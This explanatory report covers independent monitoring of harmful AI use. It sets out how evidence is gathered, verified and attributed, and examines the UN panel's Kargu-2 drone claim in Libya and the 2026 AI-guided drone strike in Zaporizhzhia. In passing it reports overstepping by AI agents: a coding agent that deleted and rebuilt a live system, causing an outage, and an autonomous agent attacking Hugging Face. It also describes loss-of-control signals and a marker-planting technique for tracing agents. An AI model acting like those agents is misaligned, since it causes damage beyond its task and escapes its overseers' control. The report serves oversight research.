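# Independent monitoring of dangerous AI deployment

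## What an AI monitor looks for and how its findings are judged

Independent monitoring of AI deployment means looking for harmful or prohibited uses of AI, investigating them and publishing the results. Deployment is the use of an AI system in the world, as opposed to its training or testing. The organisation that does the monitoring, called a monitoring body, answers neither to the companies that make AI systems nor to the states whose conduct it examines. Others already do parts of this work. UN investigators report on breaches of sanctions and of the laws of war. Open-source investigators build cases from material anyone can obtain, such as videos, satellite images and public records. Public databases collect AI incidents (events in which an AI system caused harm or, in wider definitions, nearly caused it), though they rely mostly on press reports and submissions from the public.

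AI use is hard to monitor because it often leaves no outward sign. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what the machines inside are computing. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues examined how far states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements. A state can learn the broad shape of another's AI effort on its own, for instance from investments in chips and electric power, but it cannot reliably learn which computations the other runs. They judged that agreements to regulate AI-enabled weapons would have "very limited" verifiability today, and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. Part of the obstacle is political, because whatever a state reveals to prove its good conduct may also help its enemies.

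The parties with the best evidence about an AI incident usually have something to lose by sharing it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what an investigator needs: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the system could use. The provider (the company that makes an AI system or offers it to others) or the customer who runs the system holds all of this. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented case in which a financial firm uses an outside supplier's AI assistant. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, then makes an unauthorised transaction. The provider has the model and its training data, and can test whether someone tampered with them (white-box access). The firm has the prompts, the logs and a record of the assistant's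 actions, but cannot inspect the model (grey-box access). A regulator who arrives afterwards has only the inputs and outputs, and must infer the cause by probing the system or a stand-in for it (black-box access). The regulator is the only party with no stake in the answer, but its conclusion is the least certain. To learn more, it needs the provider's cooperation, for which no standard procedure exists.

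Public traces can make up for some of this. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 practitioners and listed 12 traces that an AI system operating outside human control might leave, from conversations that users post online to procurement records. They think open-source monitoring is worth building now, but accept that it cannot by itself detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Their most promising technical signal is network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. They say a monitor could watch for this traffic without privileged access, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that the cloud companies and sellers of model access are the ones who can see it. They rate detecting an AI system that copies itself or opens unexpected connections as barely feasible from outside and highly feasible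 for a regulator with access to the data.

### Four kinds of event

What evidence exists, and who has it, depends on what happened. When a state uses AI unlawfully or with reckless disregard for the people affected, for example in choosing whom to attack, the records are military secrets, and outsiders may have little more than wreckage, victims' accounts and occasional leaks.

A provider's customer may misuse a system that has many legitimate uses. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) mentions a lone operator who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. In such a case, the victim sees the intrusion and the provider holds logs tied to an account. Providers have good reason not to give everyone access to those logs. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that overly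 broad monitoring could become surveillance of legitimate research and ordinary users. If the operator runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on private machines, there may be no provider log.

A company may offer the public a product that does harm in ordinary use. Outsiders can see more in this case than in any other, because they can often sign up and try the product. The scale of the harm is harder to establish, since only the company knows how many people received which outputs. But the company doesn't see everything either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that when harm is spread thinly over many people, detecting it may depend entirely on their reports.

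An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line, may also do harm that nobody ordered. Bollinger and colleagues report that in December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business received a routine request to fix a bug, chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, and caused a 13-hour outage. There was no plan to uncover beforehand, and perhaps nobody was watching for such an event.

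A monitoring body will often open an inquiry without knowing which of these it is investigating. To the victim, a break-in that an agent improvised can look exactly like one that a criminal or an intelligence service ordered.

All four concern things that have already happened, which separates monitoring from testing before release. Testers probe a system under controlled conditions for failures that somebody has thought of, whereas the Amazon agent was working as designed when it met a situation in which the design produced a disaster. Monitoring also differs from scientific risk assessment, which expert panels and the *International AI Safety Report* carry out by weighing what research shows about AI in general. Such an assessment can give a government evidence that AI-assisted hacking is a serious danger without establishing that a particular group hacked a particular ministry in March.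 Monitoring can also extend beyond products on sale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a proposal for secure infrastructure that would let outside authorities track AI companies' internal use of their own systems.

### From the event to the response

Detection, verification, attribution, publication and response are the stages between an event and any public consequence. The publication delay is the time from the event to the first public finding about it.

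Detection is the moment when someone able to investigate first has a sign that an event took place. It can come late even in constantly monitored systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of faults in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Delay also does irreversible damage, because some of the most useful evidence, such as the exact text in a model's context when it acted, exists only briefly and operators rarely store it. Providers also update models without notice, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun stress, so an investigator who repeats an experiment a month later may be testing a different system under the same name.

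Verification means checking that the event happened as reported. The United Nations human rights office, in its 2015 guidance for commissions of inquiry, tells investigators to aim for agreement from two other independent and reliable sources, though one may be enough if the original source is first-hand and reliable. Ali, de La Bourdonnaye and colleagues (2020), in *Report on Digitally Derived Evidence Used in UN Human Rights Fact-Finding Missions*, found that second-hand sources alone, such as a charity's summary or a pattern described in public reports, could not support a finding. These rules don't fit AI well, because a provider's account of its own logs is first-hand but there is often no second source to check it against. Investigators must also preserve the chain of custody, the record of who held a piece of evidence and when, which shows that nobody altered it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun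 list preserving this record as an unsolved problem for a model or database that changes every week.

Attribution, or finding out who was responsible, can fail even when everything else has gone well. In 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an attack on its infrastructure by an autonomous agent. OpenAI had separately noticed odd activity in a test it was running. According to Chocron and colleagues, the source became clear only when the two inquiries connected, because nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. Investigators can solve such cases one at a time by combining records from several organisations, but agents can produce incidents faster than people can do this.

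As a shortcut, the researchers propose planting a marker. An authorised investigator places a distinctive phrase, such as an invented reference code, in material the agent is about to read, then asks the provider to search its logs for that phrase within a narrow window of time. If the operator rewrites incoming text to strip out such codes, the investigator can instead use features of the content that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone. The method worked well in their experiments, but it requires that the agent is still running, that a provider hosts the model, and that the provider searches honestly. It would not help with an attack that has already ended or a military system on its own servers.

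Publication brings other delays. Fairness requires a right of reply, which lets an accused party answer before a finding appears, and the answer may also need checking. Political delays can be longer. *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees* (Kapoor, 2024) describes the UN's panels of experts, small groups appointed under the Security Council to report on breaches of a sanctions regime. States, particularly the Council's five permanent members, have sometimes delayed reports that accused them or their partners. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body for inquiries into the laws of war, may publish only if every party to the conflict agrees. Ali and colleagues looked for its published findings in 2020 and found none.

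A response to a monitor's findings may come very late or never. In an April 2017 judgment, a Dutch appeal court cited what a UN panel had written about the defendant in its December 2000 report on diamonds and arms in Sierra Leone. In AI cases, the response can also come first. A provider that identifies an abusive account can close it the same day, long before anyone outside the company hears of it. That limits the harm, but the public then depends on the provider to say what happened.

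### Standards of proof

A standard of proof is how strong evidence must be before a body states something as a finding. The usual standards, from weakest to strongest, are reasonable grounds to suspect, reasonable grounds to believe, the balance of probabilities, and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

To meet the standard of "reasonable grounds to suspect", a suspicion must be supported by provable facts and not just an experienced officer's intuition, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee in testimony on openparliament.ca. Meeting the standard is enough to open an inquiry or pass a name to a prosecutor, but it does not entitle a body to say that the person committed a crime. The UN's commission on Darfur applied this standard in 2004 when it identified people who "may reasonably be suspected" of involvement in crimes.

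Under the "reasonable grounds to believe" standard, a body can report that an event occurred if it has enough evidence to justify believing so. In the version used by the UN's commission on North Korea, investigators needed a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would give an ordinarily prudent person reason to believe the event occurred. Every UN human rights mission that Ali and colleagues studied had adopted the standard. Although it is widely used, it is unclear how demanding it is. In *Chiau v. Canada* (1998), a Canadian judge called it "a bona fide belief in a serious possibility based on credible evidence" and placed it below the balance of probabilities. Read strictly, that would let a body publish a finding that it did not think more likely than not, and few people who read the headline would realize this. UN commissions are free to set their own threshold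 and may well aim higher. But the lower threshold can still have serious consequences. According to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Weighing Evidence*, it applies to some of the facts that can make a person inadmissible to the country.

Under the balance of probabilities, a body can find that a violation took place if the evidence makes it more likely than not. The UN's commission on Libya used this standard in 2011. Panels of experts have no fixed standard, but an author cited by Kapoor says that in practice they use one close to this. The labels can be misleading. UN guidance lists the 2010 inquiry into Israel's interception of an aid flotilla as using the balance of probabilities, but the inquiry's members wrote that the evidence had to make them feel "sure".

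Criminal courts, which can convict and imprison people, require proof beyond reasonable doubt. UN commissions do not use this standard. A monitoring body that required it would publish very little, since it can rarely compel witnesses to testify or seize servers.

One event can require several findings, and the evidence may be strong for one and weak for another. UN guidance separates what happened, whether it broke the law, and who was responsible. For example, photographs may establish that a drone hit a convoy. They may not help establish whether the drone was acting as an autonomous weapon (one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, though the term's limits are disputed), because that depends on its software. Which army launched it is a separate question. A report that states one standard of proof at the start and then combines these findings gives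 readers less information than it appears to.

### Independence

Independence depends on who appoints the investigators, who pays them and who controls the evidence. A body can be independent in one of these respects but not in another. For example, members of the UN's panels of experts serve as individuals and may not take instructions from governments, but any member of the Security Council can block a candidate without giving a reason. The Council also usually decides each year whether to renew a panel, and any permanent member can veto the renewal.

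The panels' funding is more secure, because most of them draw on the UN's regular budget. The exception is the team that monitors sanctions on the Taliban, Al-Qaida and Islamic State, which depends on voluntary contributions to a trust fund that states can stop making. For AI, the obvious worry is money from the industry, and Bollinger and colleagues regard sustained funding from outside it as the most effective single reform.

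Even a well-appointed and well-funded body is likely to be weakest at gathering evidence. The Security Council urges states to cooperate with its panels, but Kapoor records that a number have refused. Investigators' safety also depends on who controls the area where they work. In 2017 militia members murdered two of the UN's experts during fieldwork in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to a UN board of inquiry. An AI monitoring body would face less physical danger in most of its work, but it would depend more on those it investigates, because a company can hold the only copy of the relevant logs. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes that cloud companies give researchers a controlled view of deployed systems that is sufficient for an investigation but doesn't expose the model's internals. The company would still decide what the view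 included, unless a law or contract took that decision away from it.

### Four questions for any case

The same four questions apply to investigations of a drone strike, a chatbot or a stolen database: what the investigators could see, what access they were refused, what proof they required before calling something a finding, and how long they took. Refused access matters because a body that found nothing after searching everywhere can publish much the same conclusion as one that found nothing because a ministry or company turned it away, though only the first has learned something. The question about proof includes whether the investigators applied the same standard to the event, the role of AI and the responsible party. Time is counted from the event, not from the day the inquiry opened.

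## The UN report on Kargu-2 drones in Libya

In March 2021, six investigators on the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that "lethal autonomous weapons systems" had attacked retreating fighters in Libya the year before. They named one such weapon, the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. By the end of May, news outlets were asking whether a machine had hunted people without a human operator for the first time. The claim takes up two paragraphs of the 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), which is mostly about illegal shipments of weapons and fuel, abuses by armed groups and frozen money. The report gives good evidence that Turkey had broken an arms embargo, but very little that the drones had chosen their own targets.

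The UN-recognised Government of National Accord, which held Tripoli, was at war with forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, who had been attacking the city since April 2019. Turkey armed the government, while the United Arab Emirates and Russia, among others, armed Haftar. The Kargu-2 is a quadcopter that weighs about seven kilograms and has a range of about ten kilometres. It is a loitering munition, a drone that can hover over an area until a target appears and then destroys itself in the attack.

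### How a sanctions panel works

The Security Council imposed the embargo in 2011 and set up a committee to oversee it. The Council also created the panel, whose experts collect evidence, write to the governments and companies they suspect, and report to the committee. The committee discusses the report before the Council publishes it. A panel can recommend sanctions against a person or group but can't impose them. Its mandate can also lapse, as the North Korea panel's did after a Russian veto in 2024.

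UN panels have no subpoena powers, so if a government refuses to hand over shipping records, a panel can only report the refusal. Between October 2019 and February 2020, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya sent states 91 letters and received 55 replies. Turkey answered four of the eight letters it was sent. The panel later found that Jordan, Turkey and the Emirates had repeatedly breached their duty to cooperate, because they had ignored its questions about arms supplies or answered without detail. Haftar's side also stopped responding.

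Panels have working standards instead of legal powers. A Security Council working group set these out in 2006 in document S/2006/997. The working group recommended that experts rely on verified documents, concrete evidence and, wherever possible, what they can see and photograph on site. It also recommended that they corroborate what confidential sources tell them, give accused parties a right of reply, and leave four weeks for editing and translating the report. In *Resolution 1732* (2006), the Security Council took note of these recommendations "with interest" and asked its subsidiary bodies to take note of them as well.

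The Libya panel added its own rules. When members couldn't inspect something in person, they would look for several independent sources. They would not treat social media posts as evidence without corroboration. If naming a source would put someone in danger, they would leave out the details and store the evidence in a secure UN archive. Five of the six members had to agree to the text.

The panel was much less clear about its standard of proof. It promised "the highest achievable standard" in the body of the report, but that standard varies with how much access the investigators get. An annex on violations of the laws of war is more specific but contradicts itself. It first requires reasonable grounds to believe that an incident occurred, then gives the standard as "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is far stricter.

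The panel's method worked well in the case of the cargo ship Bana, where several kinds of evidence supported one another. In January 2020, the ship left the Turkish port of Mersin, declared that it was going to Tunisia, and switched off its tracking signal for more than two and a half days. The panel obtained a receipt showing that the ship had refuelled in Tripoli during that time, photographs from on board showing howitzers and anti-aircraft guns, and written testimony from three crew members, who described Turkish soldiers travelling with the cargo. But the panel got the testimony only because Italy had seized the ship in Genoa and arrested its captain. Its best case on arms deliveries to Tripoli therefore depended on a state with coercive powers that the panel lacked.

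### What the two paragraphs assert

The report mentions the Kargu-2 while explaining how illegal arms deliveries changed the course of the war. On 27 March 2020, the prime minister in Tripoli, Faiez Serraj, announced an offensive called Operation Peace Storm. According to paragraph 63, Turkish frigates and anti-aircraft guns kept Haftar's aircraft away while howitzers and rocket launchers supported the breakout from Tripoli. Supply convoys and retreating fighters were then "hunted down and remotely engaged" by larger armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability. In paragraph 64, it wrote that the armed drones and autonomous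 weapons had subjected the retreating units to "continual harassment".

The panel was claiming that autonomous weapons took part in the fighting, not only that Turkey had delivered them. But it gave no date or place for any attack, and no number of drones or strikes. Because of the word "or" in paragraph 63, a reader can't tell which weapon hit which convoy. In paragraph 64, the panel stated that autonomous weapons harassed the retreating troops, but it didn't name the Kargu-2. Among the weapons that reached the government's side, the panel had also recorded an Israeli-designed Harpy, a loitering munition that homes on radar signals. Many people already regard the Harpy as an autonomous weapon, so the panel may not have meant only the Kargu-2.

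The sentence about data connectivity describes weapons that could attack without a link to their operator. The panel didn't say whether the drones flew without a link in these attacks, or who or what had selected the targets.

The report also didn't say that the drones had killed anyone. The "significant casualties" in paragraph 64 are Pantsir S-1s, which are vehicle-mounted air defence systems. Their crews may well have died too, but the panel didn't mention them. Several readers took the casualties to be people. A George Mason University news item, *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), said that, according to the UN, the Kargu-2 had contributed to the casualties. An article in The Verge, reprinted for law students in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, said that Haftar's forces had suffered the casualties. Connecticut Public (2021) read the passage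 more carefully and noted that the report did not explicitly say the weapons had killed anyone.

### What evidence the panel offered

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya had a reason to say little about autonomy. This part of its work was to record breaches of the embargo, and sending a Kargu-2 to Libya is a breach whether or not the drone picks its own targets. A table of illegal deliveries in the panel's report lists Turkey as responsible and 27 May 2020 as the date the weapon was identified. For details, the table refers to annex 30, a one-page infographic on the Kargu-2 that paragraph 63 also cites.

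The sentence about programming has no footnote. A note on the heading lists six sources for the whole discussion of how the war changed: confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, the panel's own analysis, a policy brief, a think tank article, and social media commentary. A reader can't tell which of these, if any, described how operators had programmed the drones. The panel had promised not to rely on social media commentary without corroboration.

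The evidence for the claim cannot be identified. Steve Trimble's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*, in Aviation Week, says that a footnote attributes the claim to a single confidential source. But that footnote, in paragraph 63 of the UN report, belongs to the next sentence, which is about a Turkish system that jammed Haftar's drones.

The passage does badly by the 2006 standards. The panel cited no document or first-hand observation to support its claim about the drones' programming. Its members reached Libya in late November 2020, months after the retreat from Tripoli, and the pandemic restricted their other travel. They may have had a well-placed military source whose evidence went into the secure archive, but the standards also called for corroboration, and readers cannot tell whether the panel found any.

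It is also unclear whether the panel gave anyone a right of reply on this point. It wrote that it had offered one in "the majority of incidents" it covered, and Turkey had been slow to answer questions of any kind. But the two paragraphs don't include a response from Turkey or STM, or say whether the panel asked for one. Turkey and STM both later denied the claim publicly. If the panel had obtained their denials before publishing, it could have printed them beside the allegation and would probably have had to explain why it didn't believe them.

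The panel qualified other claims in the same report. It wrote that another Turkish drone, the Anka, was "probably" supporting the offensive, and put its confidence above 80 per cent based on images of wreckage. It also acknowledged that its pictures were too poor to identify the weapon behind explosions that killed 17 civilians at Qasr Bin Ghashir in June 2020. The panel did not qualify its sentence about autonomous programming, though an outsider would find a drone's programming much harder to establish than its model.

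### From the offensive to the headlines

The panel gave no date for the attacks. News stories often put them in March 2020, when the offensive began, but Haftar's forces did not withdraw from the outskirts of Tripoli until early June. Counting from the announcement of the offensive therefore gives the longest possible delay.

| Date | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2020 | Serraj announces the offensive | 0 |
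| 27 May 2020 | The panel identifies the Kargu-2 in Libya | 61 |
| 24 January 2021 | The period covered by the report ends | 303 |
| 18 February 2021 | The committee receives the report | 328 |
| 8 March 2021 | The panel sends it to the president of the Security Council | 346 |
| 20 May 2021 | The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists publishes an article on the passage | 419 |
| 29 May 2021 | Axios runs its story | 428 |

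The publication delay was therefore between nine months and a little under a year. Most of it came from the reporting schedule. The panel knew by late May 2020 that the weapon was in Libya, but the public learned of it only when the next full report came out. Diplomacy and editing added very little, since the panel delivered its report 25 days after the reporting period ended and sent it to the Council 18 days later. The panel had a faster channel for urgent matters, but the 13 updates it sent that way, including two in early 2020 on suspicious flights from the Emirates, went to the committee and not to the public.

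The press took another 73 days to report the passage. The report was public from March, but Trimble writes that the passage went unnoticed until the Bulletin's article, by the analyst Zachary Kallenborn. The panel had done nothing to draw attention to it. The report's summary doesn't mention autonomous weapons, and a journalist looking for news about AI had little reason to read a chapter on an arms embargo. The panel would presumably have put the claim in the summary if it had considered it a major finding, so the omission is some evidence that the panel meant the passage as military background.

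The story spread within days. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reported that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers in Libya. It said that "if confirmed" this would probably be the first known killing by a weapon of its kind, but nobody has published evidence confirming it.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Much of the argument that followed was about definitions. In August 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross described how an autonomous weapon selects its own targets. The weapon's sensors respond to a "target profile", a general description of a type of target, so the user doesn't choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack.

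The panel instead tested whether the weapon needed a data link. That test is too broad, because a drone can operate without one in at least three ways. The operator may enter coordinates for the drone to fly to, a Kargu function described in a 2018 STM promotional video. The operator may also select a vehicle on a screen for the drone to follow. In both cases, a person has chosen the target. In the third case, the drone searches an area and selects a target itself, and only this case fits the Red Cross's description. The panel's use of the word "find" suggests that it meant the third case, but it didn't explain what the drones could find, or how.

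*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), draws a similar distinction. If the Kargu-2 could carry out every step of a strike and tell many kinds of target apart, it would meet most definitions of an autonomous weapon. If it only locked on to a target and tracked it by camera, it would be closer to a heat-seeking missile. The institute guessed that the drones fell somewhere in between, perhaps able to distinguish people from cars and buildings but probably unable to set priorities or apply the laws of war. It also pointed out that programming a weapon for a mission is a form of human control.

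Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations objected that the event wasn't new. According to Utrecht University's summary, she argued that armies had been using loitering munitions for some time, and that the only new thing was that a UN report had called them lethal autonomous weapons systems. Her main example was the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh. If she meant the war of autumn 2020, it is a poor precedent, because it came after the retreat from Tripoli. But Azerbaijan had already used Israeli loitering munitions there in 2016, and the Harpy, another loitering munition, dates from the 1980s. Under a broad enough definition, even a land mine is an autonomous weapon, because it goes off without anyone choosing the victim.

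Kallenborn replied that the type of target matters. Older loitering munitions mostly home in on radar signals, which a child walking down a street doesn't emit. The Kargu-2, according to STM, uses machine learning to recognise targets including people, and such software could mistake a child for a soldier. This is a good reason to worry more about the Kargu-2 than the Harpy, but the drone's capabilities don't help establish how anyone used it in Libya.

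### Whether anyone could have seen it

The two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested about whether the Kargu-2 had attacked people autonomously. Kallenborn thought the panel's text "heavily implies" that machine learning had guided the attacks. Jack McDonald, who lectures on war at King's College London, accepted that people could use the drone autonomously but said that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that howitzers and long-range missiles had struck in the same fighting, which makes it hard to trace any casualty to one weapon. Kallenborn himself told George Mason University that the drone could attack people autonomously, but that nobody knew whether it had and that this would be difficult to verify.

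It would be difficult to establish whether the drones acted autonomously, because autonomy is in the software. According to UNIDIR, witnesses on the ground would have struggled to tell whether the drones had a link to an operator, since an autonomous drone looks just like a piloted one. Videos and satellite images have the same limitation. Someone recording radio signals nearby might have noticed that there was no control link, but that would not have shown whether a person had chosen the target before launch. The people most likely to know were the operators and their Turkish advisers, who also ran signals intelligence for the offensive. Turkey was not answering the panel's questions about its arms supplies.

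Wreckage is more promising because it can show which processor and software a drone carried. In 2026, investigators found physical evidence of autonomy in a drone that came down in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. But UNIDIR warned that even taking a weapon apart won't always reveal what it can do. It is harder still to establish what a weapon did on a particular day without its logs.

That left the manufacturer's description, which people on both sides used. In *Loitering munitions*, Bode and Watts (2023) compared what STM said about the Kargu-2 before and after the panel's report. Before the report, the company advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and deep learning algorithms. Afterwards, it said that the operator performed the whole strike, in line with the "Man-in-the-Loop principle". STM had a commercial reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy before the report and to play it down afterwards,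 so neither version is reliable. Yet Bode and Watts found that much of what the public can learn about such weapons comes from a few sources, many of them connected to the manufacturers.

The denials don't settle much either. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported STM's denial. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, conceded that Turkey could field the capability "technologically", but said that its forces had clear rules about who gives the final order and never attacked a target they hadn't fully identified. He was denying only that the capability had been used. His account is plausible, but no outsider could check it. He was also speaking about the Turkish armed forces, whereas the panel had described an offensive by Libyan government forces with Turkish support.

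STM has since gone back to advertising autonomy. In 2026 it announced the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" by a swarm of 20 Kargu drones at a military exercise. Describing a live-ammunition test near Ankara, STM wrote that the drones flew to the area, divided themselves among three targets, and attacked "upon a single operator command". The company evidently calls a swarm autonomous even when a person orders the strike. None of this is evidence of what an earlier version of the drone could do in 2020.

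Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, thought the debate over a first robot killing was misguided. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he argued that commanders are responsible for a weapon whether or not anyone supervises the final attack, and that they can use an autonomous one lawfully, for instance by confining it to places without civilians. He thought the most relevant question for Libya was whether the drones could recognise people who were wounded or trying to surrender, whom the laws of war protect. Retreating troops are likely to include many of them. To judge whether the attacks were lawful, an investigator would need to know who was in the area, what the operators knew about them and whether anyone could call off a strike. The panel investigated other attacks in Libya for breaches of the laws of war, but its two paragraphs on the Kargu-2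 attacks don't address whether they were lawful.

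## The drone wreckage from Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian attack drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. It failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two other civilians, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. On 24 August, the New York Times reported that the drone had no human pilot (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). The article relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said that operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, and that its software chose the exact target, most likely a propane tank, once it got close.

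The UN panel in Libya never explained how it knew what the Kargu-2's software did. The Ukrainian investigators had computers from the drones and said they could read the code. Their evidence of autonomy is therefore much better than the panel's, although outsiders have seen only part of it.

### From the first sightings to the report

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia builds in large numbers. Ukrainian officials say Russia began testing an AI-guided version over Zaporizhzhia in May, and Ukrainian forces had noticed it before the fatal strike. According to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026), Ukrainian forces shot down several in late June. On 1 July, BlackSeaNews' *Дрони "Молнія" почали атакувати об’єкти без антени управління* (2026) reported that a Molniya with no control antenna had hit a Ukrainian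 facility, citing Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister. He called it a bad sign.

The weapon was therefore detected before the event, and the 49 days were spent establishing what had happened and reporting it. The newspaper had access fairly early, since its photographer photographed an investigator with a recovered Molniya on 24 July. The reporters presumably spent some of the remaining month checking, because they sent photographs of the drones' computers to the manufacturer and waited for a reply.

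The strike was one of many. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that, according to the city's acting mayor, Regina Kharchenko, Russian drones hit petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July. Her count doesn't separate autonomous drones from piloted ones, because that would require examining the wreckage of each drone.

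### What each piece of evidence proves

The investigators found no antennas through which an operator could have communicated with the drones. A drone without an antenna can't receive commands by radio, but pilots steer some drones through a fibre-optic cable. A drone with no link at all, like the Kargu-2, may only be flying to preset coordinates. An explosion can also tear off an antenna, though this can't explain why drones that came down intact had none.

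The fatal drone was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an exiled Russian news outlet's detailed summary of the newspaper's report. This evidence comes from the flight, so it doesn't depend on what survived the explosion. It rules out the usual arrangement, in which the drone sends video to a pilot by radio. A silent drone could still receive orders, but not without an antenna, so the two observations together make live radio control very unlikely, though they don't show how the drone picked its target.

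The third item is the computer, a Jetson Orin from the American chip company Nvidia. It costs a few hundred dollars and can run image recognition on board, without an outside connection. Reporters could check this item outside Ukraine, and Nvidia confirmed the model from their photographs. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Kramer that the module "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI.

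The wreckage is weaker evidence about any particular strike. A drone that navigates by comparing the ground below with stored pictures needs a computer like the Jetson, even if a person set its destination in advance, so DroneXL is wrong to argue that a drone flying to preprogrammed coordinates would have no use for one. A camera can have an even more ordinary purpose. *Russia adopts low-cost navigation workaround for Molniya attack drones* (Chang, 2026) describes Molniyas that use a camera to read an onboard civilian compass, which keeps them on course when Ukraine jams satellite navigation.

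Ukrainian officials also found terrain images on the module, which let the drone follow landmarks. The images explain how the drone could reach the right part of the city without a pilot or a satellite signal, but not who chose the target. If anything, they weaken the argument based on the computer's presence, because they show that the computer had another use.

The code is the most important item. Officials said it showed which types of object the developers had trained the system to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. A drone that only follows a route to fixed coordinates doesn't need to recognise propane tanks. Code shows what a system could do and what its makers intended, so DroneXL slightly overstates the evidence when it calls the code proof of what the hardware was doing. To establish what the drone did on 6 July, an investigator would want a flight log, ideally with the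 camera frame in which the software selected a target. The officials described code and stored images but no log, which may be why Kramer wrote that the target was "most likely" a propane tank.

Even the code isn't sufficient without the first two items. Both armies already use recognition software in what soldiers call the last mile, where it follows a target that a pilot has picked, and this code might do the same job. But a pilot needs a link to pick a target in flight, and these drones apparently had none. The case for autonomy is that the software could recognise targets and nobody was connected to the drone to choose one.

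### How autonomous the drone was

On this evidence, the Molniya fits the Red Cross's description of an autonomous weapon, because its sensors responded to a general type of target and no person chose the specific object. Its autonomy was still narrow, because people chose the petrol station and the software only had to find something there to hit. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Kramer's headline, which described the drone as "guided entirely by AI", and *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) both suggest much more autonomy than that.

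The software didn't select the three people who died, either. It was searching for a propane tank and never reached one. An investigator would need to determine separately whether the weapon was autonomous and whether its autonomy caused the deaths, and the evidence for the second is weaker. A human pilot might have steered around the building, or seen the people and turned away, but pilots crash drones too. Bondar said only that the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths, which allows for earlier undocumented cases.

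The code may matter more as evidence of intent. A pilot who hits a propane tank can say that it looked like a military vehicle. If developers trained a system to find propane tanks, someone decided in advance to attack them. Local air defence officials told Kramer that the test drones had been targeting pumps and tanks at petrol stations, along with military recruitment centres. The officials said they didn't know why. A war crimes investigator would still have to establish whether a given petrol station was a lawful target, but could much more easily show that the attacker meant to hit it.

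### What outsiders could check

In Kramer's account, everyone who examined the wreckage worked for or alongside a party to the war. Ukraine has an interest in publicising Western chips in Russian weapons, since it wants its allies to enforce their export controls. This is no reason to think its investigators invented the code. Their description is specific, and a forgery would be embarrassing if exposed. But a monitoring body couldn't adopt their finding without seeing the evidence.

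Some of the AI-guided drones had failed to explode, and officials showed the newspaper's reporters the debris of two. Meduza noticed that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Kramer writes that the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack" was unencrypted, but this could refer to the chip from the fatal drone or one from another drone in the same wave. If investigators read the code on an intact drone, their finding about the one that exploded is an inference from its similarity to the others. That inference is reasonable, but Russia was testing the system and may have loaded different software from one flight to the next.

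Nvidia's confirmation doesn't fill this gap, because a photograph can identify a circuit board but not the files on it or the street where the drone came down. Three months later, Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) repeated that no human took part in the final choice of target, but it still relied on Ukrainian specialists and on what Ukrainian soldiers and experts had told the New York Times.

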